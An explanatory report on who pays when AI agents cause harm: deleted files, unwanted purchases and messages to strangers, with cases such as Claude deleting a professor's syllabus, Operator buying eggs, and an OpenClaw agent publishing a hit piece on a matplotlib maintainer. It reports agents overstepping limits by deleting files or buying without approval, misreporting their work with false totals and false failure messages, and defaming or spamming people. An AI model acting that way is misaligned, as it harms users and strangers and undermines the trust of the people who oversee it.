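William Baude, a constitutional law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude in early November 2026 to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, then went to lunch. When he came back, Claude had left a message admitting that it had deleted the final syllabus for his current course and a year of class notes from 2023. According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude had found one incorrect page reference but had not changed the lecture notes.

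Baude recovered everything through Dropbox. He publicly described the episode as a warning and advised people to back up their files before giving an agent access to them. Sina's report includes no response from Anthropic or mention of a refund.

Reports differ on what Claude told Baude about recovering the files. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reports, in Polish, that Claude said the files could not be restored, while Sina reports that it said they had not been restored yet. Sina's version is more likely, because in it Claude also asks whether Baude could restore them from Dropbox or wanted Claude to try. If that version is correct, Claude did better than the Replit agent, which told its user that a rollback was impossible when in fact it worked. Claude also reported the deletion before Baude had noticed it, which matters because storage services often keep deleted files for only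 a limited time.

The largest reported loss is also the least certain. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* relays a story from the newspaper *Aftonbladet* about *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish television show due to start on TV4 on 22 November 2026. *Aftonbladet*'s sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had decided to "let an AI agent into the server" while finishing the season, and that the agent then permanently deleted the whole edited show. The producers blamed a "technical breakdown", which neither confirms nor rules out an agent's involvement.

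The raw footage evidently survived, since editors are cutting the season again for 2027. The loss was editing work, reportedly hundreds of days of it, and a missed premiere. If the sources are right, Mastiff bears the editing cost unless its contracts or insurance shift it to someone else, and TV4 lost a show from its autumn schedule without having chosen to use the agent. Mastiff is the hardest of these users to excuse for lacking a second copy, because it is a company whose business depends on its recordings.

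### How vendors answer reports

Most people who lose files to an agent don't make the news, but some post on the vendor's forum or bug tracker. On Google's developer forum, *CRITICAL BUG* reports that Antigravity, a Google coding program built around agents, wiped a user's entire C: drive, the main disk of a Windows computer. In a reply the user posted, the agent warned that writing new data to the disk could overwrite the deleted files, and suggested looking for copies in Microsoft's OneDrive or using recovery software. The advice was sensible, but the user had to carry it out. The agent also wrote that it assumed "full responsibility", but that statement brought the user no compensation from Google.

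Another thread, *Bug Report*, concerns a safety feature in Antigravity that let users undo an agent's changes by returning to an earlier point in the conversation. The program sometimes deleted files instead of restoring their older contents. One person lost files this way twice in a day and recovered them from Git. Someone apparently from Google replied, thanking the user for "bringing this matter to our attention". The fault was in the software around the model, which makes it an ordinary product defect. *Critical Bug Report* alleges that Antigravity deleted working code after being explicitly told not to, which is closer to Craig's complaint.

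In the bug report *agent deletes user's .git*, kingarrrt describes asking Gemini CLI to repair a project's Git setup. The agent deleted the folder that held the project's history, but the user lost almost nothing because the file system took regular snapshots and one of them saved the data. As bug reports normally do, this one describes what happened and how to reproduce it. kingarrrt doesn't say what the loss was worth or who should pay for it, and a public tracker is an unlikely place to settle either question. A vendor can fix the defect and close such a report while still owing the user an answer about the damage.

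Forum posts are weak evidence about cause. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, on OpenAI's forum, one contributor reports that the Documents folder on a friend's Mac emptied on 22 September 2026, the day the friend first installed the Codex app. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show which command deleted the files. Another contributor says that deletions spread to colleagues' devices and that messages also began to vanish. Shared cloud folders could explain the spread, because they copy a deletion to every connected machine. The same kind of synchronisation helped Baude, but it can spread a loss when the service keeps no older version. A coding agent is a less obvious explanation for the missing messages.

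### Where the losses fell

The table groups the reported cases by outcome. "Lost" means that no recovery is known.

| Outcome | Cases | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restored from the user's own copies | Baude's notes and syllabus (Dropbox); kingarrrt's project history (disk snapshot); an Antigravity user's files (Git) | The user, in time and effort |
| Restored by the vendor | None | Nobody |
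| Lost | All but one of Gupta's files; Craig's 48,218 files and Git history; the edited Swedish season, if an agent deleted it | Gupta; Craig; Mastiff, with a delay for TV4 |
| Recovery unclear | Yue's email; the Antigravity user's C: drive; the Mac user's documents | The user, at least at first |
| Compensated by the vendor | None known | Nobody |

The people who recovered their files had a copy that the agent had not deleted. Recovery did not visibly depend on which vendor's agent deleted the files or how strongly it apologized. In the database cases, Railway and AWS could restore data because they ran the servers, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally keep a copy of a customer's hard disk.

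Users therefore seem to bear these losses by default. The evidence is skewed, because someone who receives a quiet refund has less reason to post about it than someone who loses everything. Still, the loss stays with the user by default if there is no routine way to shift it, and Hua and colleagues explain why none exists. People have to review each complaint, which is slow and subjective. Standard contract terms can cap what a company owes well below the damage. The company may also hold the logs that a user needs to prove the claim, although this matters less when the agent runs on the user's own machine.

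### Whether users should bear them

One argument for leaving the loss with users is that they decide which folders an agent can open and know which ones matter. Anthropic could not have known that one document on Baude's computer was the only current version of his syllabus. Users can also protect themselves cheaply. An ordinary storage account made the loss of a year of notes only an inconvenience. If vendors paid for every deleted file, people would have less reason to keep copies, and careful customers would pay higher prices to cover careless ones. Some users would also make false claims, because a vendor can't easily check what was on an erased disk.

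The opposing argument is that vendors sell agents to work unattended. Baude left the agent working while he was at lunch, which is roughly the intended use. A vendor that removes routine approval prompts, as Anthropic has done by default for many subscribers, can't place much blame on the user for not watching.

Watching the agent's commands might not have helped. Gupta would have seen commands to create a folder and move files into it, just as he had asked. Craig would probably have seen a command to clear out a test copy. In both cases the danger came from the state of the disk, which the agent was better placed than the user to check before acting. A user could foresee that an agent might delete something, particularly after the publicity about Replit, but not that a request to renumber pages would lead to the loss of a syllabus. Vendors have more warning than any single user because complaints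 accumulate on their forums.

Someone like Craig could have prevented most of the permanent loss by keeping backups, which justifies reducing what the vendor owes him, but it does not excuse the vendor for an agent that leaves its test copy after being explicitly told to stay there. A fair division might have the vendor pay for the harm that would have remained even with sensible backups, such as the hours spent restoring files. Baude would then receive a modest sum, and Craig not much more. This would give vendors only a mild incentive to improve, since small claims are rarely worth pursuing.

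Vendors can do more than users to prevent these losses, which is a reason to put more of the burden on them. An agent could move files to a holding folder for a few days instead of deleting them, much as Railway now delays the deletion of a disk. This would protect every customer, including those without backups. It wouldn't prevent every loss, because an agent can write and run a script that deletes files in another way, and Gupta's files were lost without a delete command. But it would be more likely to help a home user than advice that many people will never read.

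Hua and colleagues propose a way to pay users without a lawsuit. A vendor would publish specific promises, such as no destructive action without permission, and deposit money behind each one. The harness would record every tool call so that any later change to the record could be detected. A user who spotted a breach would post a bond and file a claim, and an independent verifier would check the record. If the vendor failed to produce the record within three days, the user would win. In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. That rose to 79.8% after the researchers changed the harness to record facts such as permissions in a structured form. The system wrongly reported violations at a rate of about 7%.

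The system can check only what the records contain, so it may miss some accidents like these. Baude's case looks straightforward because the record would show a deletion command without a matching permission. But a record of Craig's session might show only an authorised command to clear the mirror, and Gupta's would show a series of permitted moves. To catch those, the vendor would have to promise a result, such as that files outside a named folder will stay unchanged, and the verifier would have to compare the disk before and after. The vendor also sets the payout in advance as a fixed sum, so a user who lost years of work would receive the same amount as one who lost an afternoon's work.

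## Unwanted purchases by voice assistants and shopping agents

An unwanted purchase is usually easier to undo than a deleted file, because the shop can take back the goods and refund the money. Shops and banks also have long-standing rules for returns and disputed charges. Many of those rules depend on whether the account holder authorised the charge, which is hard to say when she gave an agent access to her account but never told it to buy anything.

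### Alexa and the dollhouses

In January 2017 the San Diego television station XETV covered a six-year-old in Texas who had reportedly ordered a $170 dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her family's Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa. The anchor Jim Patton said "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse" on air, and viewers complained that their own Echos had tried to order one. Hackett (2017), in *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy*, blamed Amazon for turning on voice purchasing by default in a device that could not tell one person's voice from another's.

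Probably no one received an unwanted dollhouse because of the broadcast. Patton didn't think any of the orders went through. Amazon told Adweek that a voice order required a spoken "yes", so the girl would have had to make four mistakes to buy two items. Amazon had an interest in saying so, but Snopes tested two devices and could not get either to order anything without confirmation. Snopes also found no viewer who had been sent a dollhouse.

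Gizmodo reported that Amazon nevertheless offered free returns on any accidental order of a physical product. Customers therefore didn't have to prove whether a child, a television or the software had placed the order. Amazon could do this because it ran both the assistant and the shop. The offer did not help with digital goods, which customers cannot send back.

### Children's purchases and the Federal Trade Commission

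The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought three cases over digital goods. App stores had charged parents for virtual items their children bought while playing games on phones and tablets. Apple and Google settled in 2014 and together offered more than $50 million in refunds, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. Apple's share was at least $32.5 million and Google's at least $19 million.

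The legal note *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases* (2016) explains that the FTC argued that billing account holders without their "express informed consent" was an unfair practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Amazon fought the case, but in April 2016 a federal judge, John Coughenour, found it liable. The parents had not consented to each charge by setting up the accounts and giving their children the devices.

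The judge refused the FTC's request for a $26.5 million lump sum and instead ordered Amazon to run a year-long claims process, Fortune (2016) reported. He also denied an injunction against similar conduct in future. Both sides dropped their appeals in 2017, and THE Journal's *Amazon to Refund $70 Million for In-App Purchases Made by Kids* (2017) reported that more than $70 million in charges was eligible for refunds. Parents may have claimed much less. The FTC described the principle as "you must get customers' consent before you charge" them, in a statement quoted by Legal Newsline (2017).

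The principle seems to apply to agents too, since an agent, like a child, can make a purchase that the account's owner didn't agree to. But Apple, Google and Amazon were the ones billing the parents. When an agent orders from an unrelated shop, the shop bills the customer and sees only a normal order from a logged-in account. The agent's vendor could have asked for consent, but it doesn't charge for the goods. The precedent therefore fits best where one company controls both the agent and the payment.

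Refunds have also become harder for the FTC to obtain. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the agency had long used to win refunds in court does not authorise them. The FTC can still pursue refunds through a slower administrative process. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves.

### Operator and the eggs

The best-documented unwanted purchase by an AI agent cost $31.43. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, described it in *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, February 2025). He was testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that controlled its own web browser, and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He logged it in to his grocery delivery accounts so it could search, forgetting that they held his saved credit cards.

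Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart, another delivery service, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 plus $18.24 in delivery charges, fees and a tip. It reported the total as $19.68 instead of $31.43.

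Fowler had given Operator permission only to add eggs to a basket, and at a different shop. Even if Operator misread this as permission to buy, it should still have asked first, because OpenAI had told users that the agent would ask for confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI accepted the blame, telling Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and said it was introducing stricter confirmation requirements. The column mentions no refund, so Fowler apparently paid for the eggs.

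According to AARP, the American association for older people, OpenAI says the agent mode it later added to ChatGPT also asks permission before making a purchase and refuses high-risk tasks such as bank transfers.

### Muse and Dots

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can browse, choose and pay. A journalist at The Information soon tested it by having it book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica. *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a summary of the test in Le Fil IA, reports that Muse told the journalist the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, although the charge had gone through. When shown a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number, but it had booked the same stay twice. Hotel staff cancelled one booking, which saved the journalist $408 plus taxes and fees. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles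 and no person checks them before publication, so the details are less certain than Fowler's.

The journalist had asked for a room, so only the duplicate booking was unrequested. The false error message made the duplicate riskier, because a customer who believes a payment has failed has no reason to look for a booking to cancel. The hotel gave up the second payment even though it had done nothing wrong.

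Another Muse user, Matt Robb in Toronto, let the agent handle a Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that Muse negotiated a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. Robb was out, and the buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. Meta said it was investigating.

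EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) adds that Robb had turned on a setting that let Muse answer messages, but had expected it to ask again before inviting a visitor. Meta could fairly say that he had authorised replies. But inviting someone to his home is more serious than replying about the price, and a careful human assistant would have checked that he was in.

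OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, gained a payment system in November 2026. No unwanted purchase by a Dot appears to have become public. Very few cases of agents buying things against their users' wishes have been documented, and the known sums are small. Agents that can pay are new, and many people avoid using them this way. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Some users may also have returned unwanted purchases without reporting them.

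### One unwanted order, four ways to recover the money

Suppose a shopper in the United States asks an agent to show her some coffee machines. The agent instead buys one for $200 with a card saved in her account at an online shop.

**Returning the machine** is the simplest remedy, because the shopper does not have to show that anyone was at fault. If the shop accepts returns and charges $15 for postage, she recovers $185, and the shop pays to inspect and resell the machine. US federal law gives her no general right to return an online purchase, so she depends on the shop's policy. In the European Union she would normally have 14 days to cancel the purchase without giving a reason. That right excludes food that spoils quickly and hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so it would not have covered Fowler's eggs or the second Marriott booking.

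**Disputing the charge.** She could instead ask her bank to reverse the payment. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want* (November 2026) compares using an agent to lending someone your card, and warns that the bank will treat the purchase as authorised. Its main source, Aaron Painter, runs Nametag, which sells identity checks, so he has a commercial reason to stress this gap in protection. Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) is more cautious, calling the legal protections "murky".

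For a debit card, the answer depends on Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. It limits a consumer's loss from an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer". A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. If the coffee machine order met this test and the shopper reported it within two business days, she would lose at most $50.

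However, the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the card, code or other means of access to her account, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, a consumer who allows a relative or colleague to make some transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority she gave. An agent that buys a coffee machine when its user only asked to see the options looks much like a relative who exceeds that authority.

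The shopper could argue that the agent is not a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. But if no other person initiated the transfer, the bank could say that she did it herself, using software as her tool. She might do better to argue that the vendor initiated it, since the vendor is an organisation and had no authority to buy. The bank would then answer that she had given the vendor access. Her best reply may be that she shared only a shop password, which is not obviously a means of access to her bank account. She should also return the machine or refuse delivery, because keeping it would look like benefiting from the purchase.

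Regulation E therefore protects the shopper less than the FTC protected the parents. Her claim under Regulation E depends on what she handed over, while the Amazon case depended on whether the company billing the parents had obtained their consent. A parent who gave a child the card details might lose a dispute with the bank and still be owed a refund by the app store.

The Truth in Lending Act caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card use at $50. A use is authorised if the buyer had even "apparent" authority, meaning that the cardholder's conduct made the authority look real to others. A saved card and a valid login might be enough. The act also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods they did not accept, so refusing delivery could help. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI, but doesn't give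 the terms.

The agent's vendor could pay her $200. OpenAI's refund policy, *How do I request a refund for my ChatGPT subscription*, would not require this. It allows refunds of "validated unauthorized charges", but it concerns payments to OpenAI for its own service. Any payment for the coffee machine would probably be a goodwill payment. A vendor might well make one for $200, particularly if the customer has a large audience, but none of the published cases shows a vendor doing so.

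A customer's claim against the vendor would be strongest if the vendor had promised that the agent would ask before buying. OpenAI's admission about Operator shows how easily a customer might prove the breach. But if she could resell an unwanted $200 machine for $140, her loss would be only $60, which hardly justifies the court fee and a day off work, and the vendor's terms may limit her claim further. She might also try to cancel the order with the shop, since some electronic transactions statutes let a buyer undo an error that the system gave her no chance to correct.

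In practice, she should return the machine. This leaves part of the cost with the shop, which could not have known the order was a mistake. That may be tolerable while such orders are rare, but if they become common, shops will have reason to charge for returns or block agents. Steele (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that some retailers already ban agents from their sites.

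### What the payment companies record

Payment companies are trying to prevent these disputes by recording consent before payment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a system built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The card network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and charges the real card. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number.

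This would have stopped the egg purchase if Operator had been able to pay only through the wallet. But if Fowler had still logged the agent in to a shop that had his card on file, it could have used the shop's ordinary checkout instead.

The approval also creates a record of what the user authorised, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). This record protects the user if the agent orders something different from what she approved, but it is evidence against her if she approved the wrong item without reading the screen. Some shoppers will presumably approve purchases without reading, given how readily Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. OpenAI says that cards keep their existing protections for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item. A purchase would be harder to dispute if the coffee machine worked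 but the user had never wanted it.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, records a shopper's consent in digitally signed documents called mandates. If the shopper is present for the purchase, she signs a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. To let the agent buy later without her, she signs an intent mandate that sets conditions, such as a maximum price. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, use tokens issued for agents' purchases, and Visa lets the shopper set spending limits.

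Records of an agent's purchase don't help much if the companies involved can't connect them. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's vendor has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. The agent may have checked out with an access token that the user approved weeks earlier for another task.

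Luitel proposes that the vendor turn each request into limits that other companies can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and that the user approve them before the agent starts. The shop would then refuse any order outside those limits. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel points out that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence from the vendor to the shop and the payment service. Banks, too, may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's report from a banking conference, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

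Better records would also not settle who should pay. Under ordinary card rules, the shop usually bears the loss from a fraudulent online purchase, but the cardholder's bank generally bears it if the bank checked the buyer's identity, for example with a one-time code. A fingerprint check on an agent's purchase could shift the loss in the same way. But these rules cover purchases by impostors, whereas the shopper's own agent ordered the coffee machine through her real account.

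OpenAI expects users to delegate more purchases over time, which will make the records of what they approved less specific. An approval for one coffee machine at $200 leaves little to argue about, but a standing instruction to replace kitchen equipment when it breaks lets the agent decide what counts as broken and how much to spend. A signed copy of that instruction won't settle whether it covered a particular order. Robb's dispute with Meta already raised this problem, since both sides could agree that he had turned on the setting and still disagree about what it covered.

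## Agents that wrote to or about strangers

Someone who receives an agent's email, or finds that an agent has publicly attacked them, has no account or contract with whoever runs it and may never learn who that is. A shopper whose agent bought an unwanted coffee machine at least knows which shop charged her and which company sold her the agent. Strangers mostly lose time or reputation, which are harder to price than an unwanted hotel booking.

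### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the free Python charting library matplotlib, described what happened to him in February 2026 in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The first post, archived by Longterm Wiki, explains that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions. Matplotlib therefore required any new code to involve a person who could show that they understood it.

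An account called crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, proposed a minor speed improvement. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, notes that the proposal responded to a task marked "Good first issue", a label projects use for work suited to newcomers. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, the free harness Summer Yue was using when she lost her email. Shambaugh closed the proposal, as the rule required.

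On 11 February the agent published an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and posted a link to it under the closed proposal. It had searched Shambaugh's past code and the wider web for material. In the article, the agent attributed the rejection to ego and fear of competition, accused him of prejudice, and presented invented details as fact. 404 Media quotes its complaint that he had "decided that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors", a decision the project had in fact made.

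The agent then posted an apology acknowledging that it had broken the project's code of conduct. According to Particle News, matplotlib's maintainers restricted the discussion to project members and reaffirmed their rule. Particle News also reports that the article later disappeared from the agent's site, though an earlier version stayed accessible. Shambaugh noted that the article was still up after the apology, so it probably stayed up for at least a few days.

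GitHub hosted both the account and the article. Shambaugh asked GitHub's staff not to delete the account, because he wanted a public record. He also asked the person running the agent to shut it down. The account went quiet soon afterwards. It isn't clear whether GitHub or the agent's owner stopped it.

### What the operator said

The agent's user, whom Shambaugh calls the operator, came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent was supposed to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and submit the fixes. It was also supposed to blog often so the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

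The operator said they supervised the agent through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also wrote, "I did not instruct it to attack your GH profile", and denied having reviewed the article before it appeared. Between those two denials, the operator wrote that they "did tell it what to say or how to respond", which contradicts the rest of the statement and is almost certainly missing a "not". After the complaints arrived, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running.

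The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, a text file that OpenClaw gives the model at the start of each session to define its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to champion free speech and not to "stand down" when it was right. Its "Only Real Rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The file also invited the agent to rewrite it. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the operator could not say when some of the lines were added. The operator assumed the file had gradually changed after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

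Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. He found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the article appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account. It is much weaker evidence about whether the operator ordered or approved the attack, because the operator could have sent one short message telling the agent to hit back, and nobody outside has the logs. The main evidence on that question is the word of the anonymous operator, who has a reason to play down their part.

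### "I did not tell it to"

If the operator's statement is true, the operator never asked for an attack on anyone, and the configuration file was mild by the standards of people who try to make models misbehave. It included a rule against being an asshole. Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was, and he quotes another blogger who called it "very tame". He also describes the attack as the first of its kind, so the operator had no earlier case to learn from.

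The operator gave the agent a website, told it to publish often and told it not to ask before responding to people. Together these choices meant that no human would read the article before it was published. Even without predicting a vendetta, the operator had reason to expect that a language model writing about its dealings with named people would sometimes publish something false about one of them, since models were already notorious for inventing facts. Holding posts as drafts until somebody had read them would have taken a few minutes a day.

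In a comment on GitHub, the agent defended its operator by arguing that a boss who corrects an employee only after an incident "bears less responsibility" than one who urges restraint beforehand. This seems backwards, because a boss who says nothing until someone complains has usually supervised badly. The agent also asked what an operator can do beyond adding a note to an agent's instructions, but the operator could have switched it off or revoked its access to the website. The comment is weak testimony for the same reasons as the confessions of the Replit and PocketOS agents.

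The defence is weakest for the days after publication, when the operator knew about the complaints. In *Byrne v Deane* (1937), an English appeal court accepted that the owners of a golf club could count as publishers of a notice someone else had pinned to their wall, because they knew about it and left it there. An operator who controls the site and knows what an agent has posted there is in much the same position. The operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days.

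The operator's failure to read the article puts them morally at fault, but it might help them in an American court if Shambaugh were treated as a public figure in this dispute. A public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, and someone who has never read an article can hardly have doubts about it. A private person usually has to show only that the publisher was careless about the truth. American law also largely protects opinions, and much of the article was opinion about Shambaugh's motives, so his best claim would rest on the invented details.

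Saying "I did not tell it to" is therefore a defense against an accusation of malice, but not of carelessness. Shambaugh thinks the agent's exact degree of autonomy matters little to the public, since either version shows that personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. It matters a lot to the operator, because ordering the attack would be much worse than failing to prevent it.

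### Nobody to sue and little to claim

Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location but withheld them because he didn't want a witch hunt. He could probably have sued an unnamed defendant and asked the court to order GitHub to disclose its account records. But American courts commonly require some evidence of a valid claim before they identify an anonymous speaker, and the records might have led only to a disposable email address.

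The other parties were no easier to pursue. OpenClaw's volunteers gave their software away and did not run this agent. The operator had switched between models from several developers so that none of them saw everything the agent was doing, which would have made misuse harder to detect. GitHub could rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects American platforms from liability for what others post.

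Shambaugh also had little loss to claim in court, partly because he had prevented it himself. He recognised that an AI agent had written the article, knew how OpenClaw worked, and spent hours that day writing a reply so that his version would spread first. He says this worked, but that "the next thousand people won't be ready". In Hacker News comments that appear to be his, he says that most other people would have had their lives devastated. He is guessing, but this is plausible for somebody whose employer finds such an article and no reply to it.

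The same week, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article that quoted Shambaugh saying things he had never said. The AI Incident Database reproduces his post listing one of the false quotations. Ars withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had generated them, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh still wanted a clearer explanation, because some readers took the retraction to mean that his story was false. But he got a correction within days and without a lawyer, because Ars had a name and a reputation to protect. On The Shamblog he called this the correct feedback mechanism, and argued for rules that would tie each agent to a responsible operator and require platforms to enforce the link.

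Some open-source projects have adopted part of this themselves. The contribution policy of Pigweed, a Google software project, bans fully autonomous contributions unless maintainers agree beforehand, in which case the bot's owner counts as the contributor. A project can enforce the policy by refusing code, but it can't control what an agent publishes on its own site after the refusal, which is how Shambaugh was harmed.

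### The AI Village's thank-you notes

The people behind AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, were easy to find. The experiment gives agents built on leading models their own computers and Gmail accounts, and a shared goal. On 22 December 2025 the goal was to do as many "random acts of kindness" as possible for a variety of people. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it.

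*Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a page by the project's organisers, AI Digest, says that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to developers and educators. The page's narrative, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and which carries a warning about possible errors, mentions one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business. The agents counted the emails they sent and had an elaborate procedure for confirming that each one had been sent.

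Claude Opus 4.5 emailed one of the notes on Christmas Day to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the episode from the experiment's public transcripts. Claude found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of one of his code changes, which reveals the author's email. It then needed several sessions to fill in and send the message. Pike berated the AI industry on the social network Bluesky and said he couldn't remember when he was last so angry. In *Thanks AI!*, Rich Hickey, creator of the language Clojure, responded just as bitterly to a similar email. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied only "Stop."

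Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, answered Willison publicly. He accepted that the organisers should have acted sooner, when the agents started emailing organisations while pursuing an earlier goal about poverty. He disputed the scale of the harm, calling the wasted time "pretty minimal". He also defended giving agents email accounts, because the project studies how they handle real-world tasks. The reply, as Willison quotes it, contains no apology.

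Binksmith is probably right that the emails took up little time, since a short one takes under a minute to read and even several hundred would take only a few hours. But the lost time was hardly what angered Pike. Willison objects that a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time, and here nobody had. The organisers also had ample warning, because in November they had described how their agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of those emails contained errors, though many went to invented addresses.

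The organisers could hardly claim that they hadn't told the agents to send the notes. Nobody chose Pike, but the organisers had asked the agents to approach a variety of people and had given them email accounts. It is therefore doubtful that the notes were unrequested, and Binksmith didn't argue that they were.

The organisers first told the agents in writing not to send unsolicited email, and then banned comments and code proposals on GitHub as well. Willison initially thought they should have disabled the accounts instead, but realised that an agent with a browser could register a new one elsewhere. By June 2026, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the organisers required agents to submit the recipient and text of each message to staff, who approved it only if it offered the recipient substantial value. They introduced this rule because agents often overestimated that value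 or ignored it. The system still relies on agents to ask for approval, but a person reviews each message they submit, which MJ Rathbun's operator never did.

Signing the notes with a model's name also misdirected some of the blame. Willison saw people angry at Anthropic for emailing strangers, although Anthropic had no part in running the experiment. But the notes named AI Village and linked to its site, so recipients could complain to someone able to stop the emails.

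### Unwanted messages in 2026

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave his OpenClaw agent access to iMessage in early 2026. It sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Boyd blamed the software, which he called "half-baked". His contacts could see whose agent it was, but messages from a user's own account can also make the user look like the author. In September a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from his Gmail without permission. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports this as an allegation, and it should be treated as one until someone publishes the logs.

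The largest documented case is iLands, a platform whose agents must earn tokens to stay active. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, described the system in a post that Smith (2026) reproduced. More than 27,000 agents each started with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, worth about a dollar per thousand, and used an average of 230 a day. An agent that earned nothing would run out in roughly two to six weeks and enter a recoverable state called "Deep Rest".

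Many of them emailed strangers to try to make money. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes at least six that wrote to Smith, a writer, within two days and offered to do his research. Codega (2026), in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, reports that an agent called Valdris asked a games site to announce its five-page adventure. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, describes an agent named Yun that was trying to earn its first $20 and called looking for work "a survival mechanic". Its profile picture appeared to show a child. Some pitches were inept, but the software maker DB Pro could not fault the targeting of the one it received.

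iLands built a system in which agents needed outside income and could write to outsiders, so begging was a foreseeable result, though perhaps no one at the company approved any particular email. Tang wrote in the post that the goal wasn't "to stress agents out" and did not mention the people receiving the emails. Tangermann could not independently verify Tang's identity.

Smith says the emails disregard CAN-SPAM, the US law on commercial email. The law allows unsolicited advertising but requires an accurate sender line, a postal address and a working way to opt out. Regulators and internet providers can sue under it, but recipients generally cannot. It could apply to an agent's email selling research for $20, but probably not to a thank-you note that advertises nothing. iLands calls itself a "user-generated agent network", so it might argue that whoever created an agent sent its emails.

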